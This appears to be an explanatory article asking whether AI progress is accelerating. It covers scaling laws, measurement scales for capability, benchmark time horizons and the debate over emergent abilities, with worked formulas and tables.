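# Is AI progress accelerating? Scaling, qualitative change and the comparison of model generations

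## What a model generation is, and what accelerating progress would mean

Chatbots and coding assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict and produce text by adjusting very many numbers called weights. A handful of companies build the strongest models. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability available at the time. A model generation is a developer's major release, usually with a new version number. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) are successive generations. Each new generation generally uses more compute, more or better data and better methods than the last, and scores higher on most tests. People disagree about whether the improvement is speeding up, whether any of it is a change in kind, and how much of it scale alone explains.

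### How developers make a frontier model

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the network processes a large body of text, cut into short pieces called tokens (a word or part of a word), and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The pretraining loss is the model's average error on text held back from training, calculated as the mean of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If p were one quarter every time, the loss would be 1.39 and the perplexity would be 4, the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes most other techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing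 the intelligence that comes out of this one simple process.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this stage teaches models, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, honest and harmless assistants. He stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on RL. A developer can therefore use RL to make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

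Since OpenAI previewed its o1 model in September 2024, developers have also used RL to train reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. These models use far more inference compute, the computation used to answer a question or do a task after training. More inference compute usually improves the result, though the gains eventually shrink. A test score therefore depends on both the model and how much inference compute it used, and two scores for the same model can differ because one tester allowed more attempts.

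Compute is a count of arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP. Data means text for pretraining and, for RL, tasks whose results someone or something can grade. Better methods and cleaner data raise algorithmic efficiency: a developer needs fewer operations to reach a given ability. Multiplying physical training compute by that gain since some base year yields effective compute. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, write its growth as a product,

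C(t) = C₀ · (gᵢ · gₕ · gₐ)ᵗ,

where gᵢ is the yearly growth factor of the developer's investment in compute, gₕ that of operations per dollar, and gₐ that of methods and data. To take invented figures, if investment doubles each year, chips deliver 1.4 times as much per dollar and methods cut the need for compute to a third, effective compute grows 8.4-fold a year.

Any of these ingredients can change between one generation and the next. A new version number may mean a new, larger pretraining run or more RL on top of an old one, and the developer decides when an improvement deserves a number. Generations are therefore poor units of time. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) imagines a company that has a much stronger model and can release it all at once after six months or in a hundred small steps along the way. Measured by places gained in a ranking, progress would appear to slow down in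 one case and surge at an unprecedented rate in the other, even though the final model is the same. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI guards against this with checks that include interpolating the best score day by day between releases.

### Four claims in one question

"AI is accelerating because of scaling" bundles together four claims:

1. The steps between generations are large.
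2. Some of the steps are qualitative, which can mean anything from an ability that appears suddenly to a job that models could not do before.
3. The steps come faster than they used to.
4. Scaling, that is, more compute and data, is the cause.

Large improvements, acceleration and qualitative change can each occur without the others. If model generations arrive at even intervals and each improves on the last by the same large amount, progress is not accelerating. Models can also go from useless to useful for some job while improving at a constant rate, and their improvement can accelerate without any qualitative change.

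The claim about cause is the hardest to check against a graph of results, because the graph doesn't show inputs. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a proposal for a common way of judging when AI speeds up its own development, suggests looking for a break in training or experimental compute that coincides with the break in progress. If there is one, compute may be the explanation, but other things may have changed in the same months. Epoch AI notes that in 2024, heavier use of RL, more inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived at about the same time. All three can also involve more computation, so "scaling" is ambiguous unless the kind is specified.

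### Level, rate and acceleration

The level is how capable models are on a given date. The rate is how much the level rises per year, and acceleration is an increase in the rate. The invented scores below all start out rising by ten points a year.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 |
| One-off jump | 100 | 110 | 120 | 145 | 155 | 165 |
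| Lasting change of slope | 100 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 160 | 180 |
| Continuing acceleration | 100 | 110 | 122 | 136 | 152 | 170 |

After a one-off jump, the level stays higher but the rate falls back to ten, whereas after a change of slope the rate settles at twenty. The jump looks bigger in year 3, at 145 against 140, and the two series separate only later. An observer with one or two data points after a breakthrough is therefore unlikely to be able to tell them apart.

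A change of slope is an acceleration that happens once, at a trend break, after which progress is steady again at a higher speed. Evidence that progress accelerated in 2024 is therefore not evidence that it is still accelerating, though it is often quoted as such. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a break in April 2024. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that combines many tests, grew about 90% faster after that date than before. When Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, it found both a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep. Several curves that keep bending upward also fitted well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

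A quantity that grows by the same percentage every year grows exponentially. Its yearly gains keep rising, so it accelerates in the plain sense, although its growth rate is constant. If the percentage itself rises, growth is super-exponential and the doubling time shrinks. In much of the public argument about acceleration, some people mean exponential growth while others mean super-exponential growth.

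### The same trend in hours, logarithms and percentages

Whether a series bends depends on the units of its axis. Suppose that the length of task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need, starts at one hour and doubles every six months. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, calls this length the time horizon. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, set out the formula that ties it to success rates. A model with horizon h completes a task of length t with probability

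p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The number β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, the formula simplifies to p = h/(h + t). The last column applies this version to a fixed test of eight-hour tasks.

| Months | Task length in hours | Doublings so far | Score on eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 11% |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 20% |
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 33% |
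| 18 | 8 | 3 | 50% |
| 24 | 16 | 4 | 67% |
| 30 | 32 | 5 | 80% |
| 36 | 64 | 6 | 89% |

Measured in hours, the gains double every half-year. On a logarithmic scale, which counts doublings, the line is straight. The percentage score, which can never pass 100, gains 9 points in the first half-year, 17 in the middle, and 9 at the end. Anyone who saw only the last eighteen months of test scores would conclude that progress was slowing.

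A simple mechanism could produce such a pair of curves. Fogelson and colleagues consider a task of n independent steps, each of which fails with probability ε. The longest task that succeeds with probability q has n = ln q / ln(1 − ε) steps, or roughly −ln q / ε. For a success rate of one half, 99% reliability per step gives about 69 steps, 99.5% gives 138, and 99.75% gives 277. Each halving of the failure rate adds less than a percentage point of reliability but doubles the task length. Which measure matters depends on the use. An engineer who checks an AI's code every few hours cares about accuracy within that interval, which cannot exceed 100%. One who wants to hand over the longest possible job cares about task length, which has no such limit.

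Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale of playing strength, which is logarithmic. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that the same programs improved exponentially on the underlying scale, where the ratio of two players' strengths is the odds that one beats the other. Some papers have nonetheless concluded that progress in chess is merely linear. Even a measure that goes to infinity can reflect a limited advance. If a system's average time between failures becomes infinite on some date, its reliability on those tasks has reached 100%. Ord regards METR's time horizon as somewhat like a time between failures, so an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks of that kind. The system might still lack skills that the tasks never tested.

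The choice of scale also affects curve fitting. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon and finds steady exponential growth. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the horizons themselves, minimizing squared error in units of time, and got a curve that began to flatten in June 2025. Their method lets the few longest horizons dominate the fit, while a fit to logarithms gives early and late models equal weight. Ge and colleagues' data end in November 2025, and they present the result as a sign that exponential forecasts are fragile but don't rule out either shape.

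### Does capability have a natural unit?

The shape of a progress curve depends on the scale, and Lewis argues that no scale is the right one for general capability. An ordinal scale gives only an order. An interval scale, such as Celsius, has steps of equal size, and a ratio scale, such as kelvin, also has a true zero, so that "twice as much" makes sense. Saying that progress is accelerating means comparing the size of this year's step with last year's, which requires at least an interval scale.

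A test score is an exact count of correct answers, but it is hard to convert into a measure of the ability people care about. A pupil who gets six answers out of ten right is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but nobody would call that pupil 50% better. Nearly all of an autopilot's value may come from the last fraction of a percent of reliability, while in scientific discovery even a low success rate could be transformative. So a ten-point gain can be a large or a small advance, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

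Combining many tests doesn't remove the difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), the paper behind the ECI, models a score as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty and α is how sharply the test separates strong from weak models. With α = 1, a rise from 27% to 50% is one unit of ability and a rise from 50% to 88% is two. These values depend on the choice of an S-curve. A different curve would space the models differently, and Lewis observes that a clipped straight line fits the data about as well. He concedes that choosing between these two curves hardly changes the broad picture, but he worries more about the tests. Designers try to make tests that separate current models, so newer tests may respond to smaller differences in ability. The index could then rise in a straight line even if real progress slowed. Separating real progress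 from changes in the tests' sensitivity requires assuming that every test follows an S-curve of the same shape.

Minutes of human time have a true zero, but Lewis argues that ability is not proportional to them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If ability were proportional to time, the gain between these two versions would implausibly exceed all progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Any quantity that doubles every six months likewise grows more in its last seven months than in all the time before. Lewis suspects that the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty, in which case a steady rise in ability would appear as exponential growth in hours.

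This argument is strong against claims such as "twice as capable", but much weaker against claims about task length in hours. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a doubling of task length might be worth roughly twice as much to them, whatever it implies about intelligence. Vaintrob (2026) makes a similar distinction in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*. She accepts that a miscellaneous set of test questions can roughly rank models and mark milestones, but rejects using it to show speed-ups or extend trends. She is less concerned about quantities that have meaning outside the test, such as human task time, the time people save with AI help, and the profits that AI agents earn.

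Each of these quantities has defects. Task times depend on who does the task. On tasks from maintaining its own code, METR found its engineers about ten times as fast as the outsiders it had hired to provide task times. Ratios of effective compute are meaningful, but a model with ten times as much of it is not necessarily ten times as able. Money, which Lewis thinks is the least bad measure, at least reflects what an improvement is worth to someone. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the revenue growth of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in early 2026, so revenue curves upward even on a logarithmic scale.

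Yet, as Todd explains, much of the upward bend in total revenue comes from combining firms that grow at different rates. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If a firm with revenue of 90 grows 3.5-fold a year and a firm with revenue of 10 grows tenfold, their total goes from 100 to 415 to about 2,100 over two years. Annual growth in the total rises from 4.2-fold to 5.1-fold, although neither firm's growth has sped up. A reader of Lewis's essay remarked that if the trend continued, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years, which suggests that the trend can't be extended that far.

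The other reply is to stop looking for the right unit and look instead for breaks that appear on several scales at once. There is some mathematical support for this. If A is ability and f(A) is any smooth rescaling of it, the slope of the new curve is f′(A) · dA/dt. Since f′(A) is the same just before and just after a sudden break, a slope that doubles on one smooth scale doubles at that moment on all of them. A gradual bend, however, can disappear on a logarithmic scale. In practice the data are a scatter of releases, so the exact factor can't be recovered, but the date and direction of a sharp break should still show after rescaling. Epoch AI looked for the 2024 break on four scales and found it on three: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests.

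Lewis answers that the scales themselves may have a kink at about the time reasoning models arrived, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. METR's task set combines very short software actions with longer projects, and he finds the upturn close to where the two meet. The ECI added many new tests from 2024 on, often in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and he calculates that these separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. He calls this far from conclusive, since tests can become sharper without distorting the abilities the index infers from them.

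The fourth scale, built from a single coding benchmark, WeirdML, showed no break, as Lewis's account would predict. The result is also consistent with a real acceleration limited to the skills that developers trained hardest, because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent RL has not focused on. The scale also has only about a year of scores from before the reasoning models, so it might have missed a real break.

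## What scaling laws predict about further increases in compute and data

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's pretraining loss, a measure of its prediction error, to the model's size, the amount of text it is trained on and the compute used to train it. Researchers fit the formula to many small training runs and extrapolate to large ones. Because the runs share a method and differ mainly in scale, they are the closest thing the field has to a controlled experiment on scaling. But the laws predict loss, and inferring what a model can do from its loss is much less reliable.

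### The founding experiments

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They varied the number of parameters, or weights, from 768 to 1.5 billion and the amount of text from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The shape of the network had little effect on the loss. When the other factors were not limiting, the loss was proportional to the number of parameters to the power −0.076, to the number of tokens to the power −0.095, and to compute to the power −0.050. Under a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the loss by a fixed factor, so doubling the parameters reduces the loss by 5%, and using ten times the compute reduces it by 11%.

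The team also calculated that its equations must fail at roughly 10²⁴ operations, give or take a factor of ten, because the compute law then predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Toby Ord puts GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the 2020 law in its original form cannot be used to predict the loss of current models.

For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text. Kaplan's team had recommended spending extra compute mostly on model size. With ten times the compute, they would make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed this partly to the earlier team's use of the same training schedule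 for every run, which made training on less text look worse than it was. When they matched the schedule to the length of each run, they found that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate.

To test the finding, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the text. On MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. The effect of compute therefore depends on how developers use it, and a scaling law holds only for one way of training.

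Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their runs in one formula:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β determine how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

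The first published values for the Chinchilla scaling law were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from the colours in one of the original plots and found that the published formula fitted them badly. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents added to the error. The uncorrected formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20.

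| Fit | E | A | B | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482.0 | 2,085.4 | 0.348 | 0.366 |

The corrected fit gives about 20 training tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods in the original study. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) later showed that the original study's parameter counts can be read in three ways, which differ by up to 15%. The ratio is close to 20 under all three.

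### How far the loss falls

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND, where C is compute. For a fixed budget, a larger model has to make do with less text. To find the best split, substitute D = C/(6N) into the formula and set the derivative with respect to N to zero. The result is

αA/Nᵅ = βB/Dᵝ.

At the best split the two penalties therefore keep a fixed ratio, and as compute grows they have to shrink at the same rate. That happens when N grows as C to the power β/(α + β) and D as C to the power α/(α + β). Both penalties then fall as the same power of compute. Writing R for the reducible loss, L − E, and K for a constant,

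R = K · C⁻ᵞ, where γ = αβ/(α + β).

γ is about 0.178 with the corrected values and about 0.154 with the original ones. At 0.178, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 0.66, and a hundredfold increase multiplies it by 0.44. The table below starts from Chinchilla's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ operations.

| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
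| 1× | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 1.974 | 0.157 |
| 10× | 235 billion | 4.1 trillion | 1.922 | 0.104 |
| 100× | 766 billion | 12.5 trillion | 1.886 | 0.069 |
| 1,000× | 2.5 trillion | 38.5 trillion | 1.863 | 0.046 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes a third of the remaining reducible loss, so the absolute cuts shrink from 0.053 to 0.035 to 0.023. After the first tenfold increase, a second cut of 0.053 would take a further 53-fold increase. A third is impossible because it would push the loss below E.

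These are long extrapolations, even if there is enough text to train on. The fit used only models smaller than Chinchilla, and Besiroglu and colleagues estimate E with a standard error of 0.03, which is nearly half the reducible loss in the 100× row.

Ord cites Epoch AI estimates that training compute was growing fourfold a year and that better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, so that effective compute grew about twelvefold a year. If these rates stayed constant, by the formula the reducible loss would fall 22% a year from compute alone and 36% a year from compute and better methods together. Neither rate would be an acceleration, because the loss would follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale and fall by a smaller absolute amount each year.

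For the percentage cuts to become larger, compute has to grow faster, methods have to improve faster, or the scaling law itself has to change. If compute grew sixteenfold a year instead of fourfold, the yearly cut would rise from 22% to 39%. The slope would change, but the absolute gains would then start shrinking again. According to Ord, better methods mostly work in the same way, by lowering the constant K without changing the exponent. A larger exponent would be a more fundamental change, because it would increase the percentage cut from every later multiplication of compute.

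### From loss to test scores

A smooth, slowing fall in loss can still produce a steep rise in a test score. Fogelson and colleagues, extending an earlier argument, explain how. They treat the tokens of an answer like the independent steps of a long task, any one of which can spoil the whole. By the definition of the loss, a model with reducible loss R gives the correct token a probability of about e⁻ᴿ, leaving aside the unpredictable part. The chance of getting all T tokens of an answer right is then

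score = (e⁻ᴿ)ᵀ = e⁻ᴿᵀ.

Here is the same series of losses, extended to smaller budgets, for answers of three lengths.

| Compute | Reducible loss | 5-token answers | 20-token answers | 100-token answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01× | 0.357 | 17% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1× | 0.237 | 31% | 0.9% | under 0.1% |
| 1× | 0.157 | 46% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 10× | 0.104 | 59% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 100× | 0.069 | 71% | 25% | 0.1% |
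| 1,000× | 0.046 | 79% | 40% | 1% |

The 20-token score gains less than a point from the first tenfold increase in compute and 15 points from the last, although the reducible loss falls by a third each time. Over the same range, progress on the short answers is already slowing, while progress on the long ones has barely begun. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the score follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest at 1/e, or about 37%. If compute grows at a steady exponential rate, a score therefore rises faster and faster until it reaches that level and then more and more slowly, even though the underlying trend hasn't changed.

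Real tests are more complicated because tokens are not independent, a model that reasons in writing can correct a mistake, and the average loss on web text may differ a lot from the loss on the answers to a particular test. Experiments are needed to show whether scores follow such curves.

### How well the forecasts have done

Forecasts are good when researchers keep the training recipe fixed and don't extrapolate too far. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted −ln(score) = A/Cᵅ, with separate values of A and α for each test. This has the same form as the formula above, but it predicts scores directly from compute, without using the loss. On models with up to 6.7 times the compute of any in the fit,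 the predictions missed by 2 points on average over twelve tests, and by 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Predicting the score through the loss did worse in their comparison, because the errors of the two steps compound, but it can also work well. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, a 2026 study of network designs, used compute to predict the loss on each task, and then the loss to predict the score. The forecast for a model left out of the fit was 0.3837, and the model scored 0.3865.

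Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, were much more pessimistic. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On others, results were noisy, showed no trend, or got worse as models grew. Just changing the text used to measure the loss could reverse which of two training sets looked better.

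The 39% figure depends partly on how Lourie and colleagues defined regular scaling. They required a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so they counted S-shaped breakthroughs as irregular. One task looked trendless in one set of experiments only because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. But tasks on which performance falls with scale contradict the assumption that lower loss always helps. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also reports tasks on which performance plateaus or declines. Its neural network, trained on the histories of other models, predicted scores on 66 tasks with an average error of 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for S-curves, so much of the irregularity is predictable.

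Forecasts are worst when small models score close to zero, because there is no trend to extend. Krajewski and colleagues left such runs out of their fits. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) found a way to use them. They gave the models hints, such as the first part of a worked solution or the whole solution with some words hidden, and measured how the score rose with the amount of help. Then they fitted a single S-curve to compute and help together and used it to predict the score without help.

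A forecast based on giving models hints used only models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations. It predicted the GSM8K score of a model with a thousand times as much compute, 25.9%, to within 3 points. An ordinary scaling law fell 13 points short, and adding models with up to 10²² operations only reduced the shortfall to 12. Under the ordinary law, the larger model's score would have looked like an unexplained leap. The results with hints showed that the smaller models had been improving all along, below the level the test could register. Some so-called emergent abilities may also improve this way before tests detect them. The method needs worked solutions or a stronger model to supply the hints.

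All these studies keep the training recipe roughly fixed, whereas developers keep changing theirs. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead examines about 7,000 existing models, mostly with public weights. It estimates the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of pretraining compute. On four of six tests, a curve fitted to one period's models also fit the next period's well. On hard mathematics problems, this top score rose from each period to the next for the same pretraining compute. The estimates don't count compute used after pretraining, so the rise could reflect better methods, more RL or both.

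Nobody outside the companies can run this check on the strongest models. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compiled a record of 62 systems up to August 2026 and found no estimate of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including all those from 2026.

### Are the returns to scaling poor?

Ord accepts that the laws are smooth and long-lasting, but argues that they show "poor but predictable scaling". If accuracy is the reciprocal of the loss, the 2020 exponent of 0.050 means that compute must rise as the twentieth power of accuracy, so halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he granted that developers had already increased compute a millionfold and halved the loss, but said that halving it again would take another millionfold increase, and that the halving after that was "probably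 game over". He also notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. He writes that in most other fields, people would take the need for such increases as a sign that an approach was failing.

The figure of a million depends on counting the whole loss as error, including the part that no model can remove. On the corrected Chinchilla fit, halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute, so a 70-fold increase more than halves it if the developer divides the compute well between model size and training text. Fogelson and colleagues, using the original values, estimate that halving it takes about 90 times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues suggested in 2020 that the reducible loss might be the more meaningful measure, and that even a small decrease in it could greatly improve quality.

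Ord also points out that the Chinchilla curve flattens even on logarithmic axes, and concludes that the returns are worse than a power law. A constant floor on the loss would produce some of that flattening anyway. But Hoffmann and colleagues saw curvature that they left unexplained, so Ord may be partly right.

The more important reply is that loss doesn't measure how useful a model is to people. "Smooth quantitative change can mask major qualitative improvements," Kaplan and colleagues wrote, comparing the loss to economic growth, whose smooth total doesn't show the inventions behind it. In the table of scores, the reducible loss falls by 0.06 between the 10× and 1,000× rows, while the share of 20-token answers that are right rises from one in eight to two in five. Neither model is good enough for a user who needs most answers to be right, but the second may be far more useful to someone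 who can check them easily. We can't tell from the loss alone where such thresholds lie.

The reply also doesn't remove the need for large increases in compute. In the same simple model, the length of answer that a model gets right half the time is inversely proportional to the reducible loss, so doubling that length means halving the loss, which takes 49 times the compute. With effective compute growing twelvefold a year, that increase takes about nineteen months. Whether it is worth the spending depends on how much the longer tasks earn. Ord allows that financial returns may rise much faster than the technical measures, perhaps fast enough for each model to pay for the next. His argument is strong as a claim about the compute needed to reduce loss, but it doesn't establish that progress in usefulness must slow.

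Forecasts of slowing returns also assume that people will keep using models in the same way. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, projected that raising a training budget from $10 million to $100 million would lift the share of AI-written programs that work from about 65% to 75%. It projected 80% for a billion dollars and only 90% for a trillion. The best recorded result was already higher than those figures when CSET published them, because users had found better ways to apply existing models.

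## Experiments on whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow

A test score can stay near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then climb steeply. Researchers disagree about whether such climbs show that scaling produces qualitative changes, partly because they use "qualitative" to mean four different things.

### Four meanings of "qualitative"

| Meaning | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
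| A discontinuity in a measure | Scores of models close together in size, on a continuous measure, with many test questions and repeated training runs |
| A new mechanism inside the model | A mechanism that the larger model has and the smaller one lacks, and an experiment in which adding or removing it changes the ability |
| Unpredictability from smaller models | Forecasts that researchers make from smaller models before they test the larger one, and that turn out wrong |
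| The crossing of a threshold of usefulness | A level of performance that the job itself requires, such as the success rate at which using the model saves time |

A change can be qualitative in one of these senses and not in the others. Suppose a job takes a person an hour, and checking a model's attempt takes ten minutes. If the model succeeds with probability p, trying the model first takes 10 + 60(1 − p) minutes on average, which is less than an hour only if p is above one in six, or about 17%. A model that improves from 15% to 20% therefore starts to save time, although its score has risen by five points and its inner workings may be much the same. Unpredictability depends on the forecaster as well as the model, so a better forecasting method can remove it without any change in the model.

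*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, distinguishes jumps that come from the metric from those that come from a new mechanism. When a jump appears, it recommends trying a continuous score, looking at easy and hard questions separately, varying the prompts, removing worked examples from them, and searching inside the model for changes that precede the jump.

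### The original claim

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argued that simply extrapolating from the smaller models' results could not predict such an ability. From published work on several families of models, they collected tests on which scores stayed at the level of random guessing up to some scale and then rose well above that level. A similarly titled survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), counts 137 abilities on their list. Here are some of them, with the scale at which each appeared. LaMDA and PaLM are Google models.

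| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-digit addition, after training to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| 3-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Doing better at mathematics problems by reasoning in writing | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| 4- and 5-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
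| MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The word-meaning test shows how such an ability can surprise people. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on it when given one example, and its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be the cause. PaLM later succeeded with a similar design and eight times the compute.

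The scale at which an ability appears can differ between models, and Wei and colleagues did not claim otherwise. GPT-3 could do arithmetic after about 2 × 10²² training operations, while LaMDA needed about 10²³ for the same tasks. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while the larger GPT-3 (175 billion) and LaMDA (137 billion) scored close to chance. Better training data may explain the difference.

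The data were also sparse. The PaLM models just before and after the jump in the word-meaning test differ tenfold in compute. With no model between them, a steep but continuous rise would look the same as a sudden one.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a simpler explanation for most of the jumps. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If each token is right with probability p, an answer of L tokens is right with probability pᴸ. As the loss falls, p rises steadily, but pᴸ can rise steeply, which produces an S-shaped score.

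| Accuracy per token | Average wrong tokens in 10 | 10-token answers fully right | 30-token answers fully right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| 0.85 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.008 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.21 |

When accuracy per token rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the share of 10-token answers with every token correct rises from 0.11 to 0.60, and the share of 30-token answers from 0.001 to 0.21. The average number of wrong tokens falls by the same amount for each equal gain in per-token accuracy, so a tester who counted wrong tokens would see no jump.

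A test with few questions makes the rise look even more sudden. At an accuracy of 0.80 per token, a model gets about one 30-token answer in 800 right. It would score zero on a test of 100 such questions almost nine times out of ten, but would get about 12 right on a test of 10,000. Multiple-choice tests also have a cutoff, because the model gets credit only if it gives the correct option the highest probability. On a question with two options, raising that probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from zero to one.

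Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by having GPT-3 models of different sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. With all-or-nothing scoring, accuracy on longer answers jumped suddenly as the models grew. When the team scored the same answers by how many tokens would have to change to make them right, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. The team also created jumps deliberately. In one case, it counted an image as correctly reconstructed only if the error fell below a chosen cutoff, which made a family of smoothly improving networks appear to acquire the skill suddenly.

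More than 92% of the jumps that researchers had marked by hand in BIG-Bench appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple choice. How much this proves depends on how many BIG-Bench tasks used those metrics. In a more direct test, Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score, the squared error of the model's probabilities, and LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared.

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, his university's institute for human-centred AI, that "the mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper concludes more modestly that some claimed abilities appear to be mirages and others may be genuine.

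Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the choice of metric explained the jumps. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved while the usual scores stayed near chance. But they thought a lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't need a long string of correct tokens.

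The explanation also assumes that accuracy per token improves smoothly on the task being tested. Scaling laws establish this only for the average over a large body of text, and the average can be smooth even if every individual skill arrives suddenly. If a model learned a thousand skills at different moments, and each removed a thousandth of the reducible loss, no single step would be visible in the total. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a theory of this kind in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks.

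### Turning points on continuous measures

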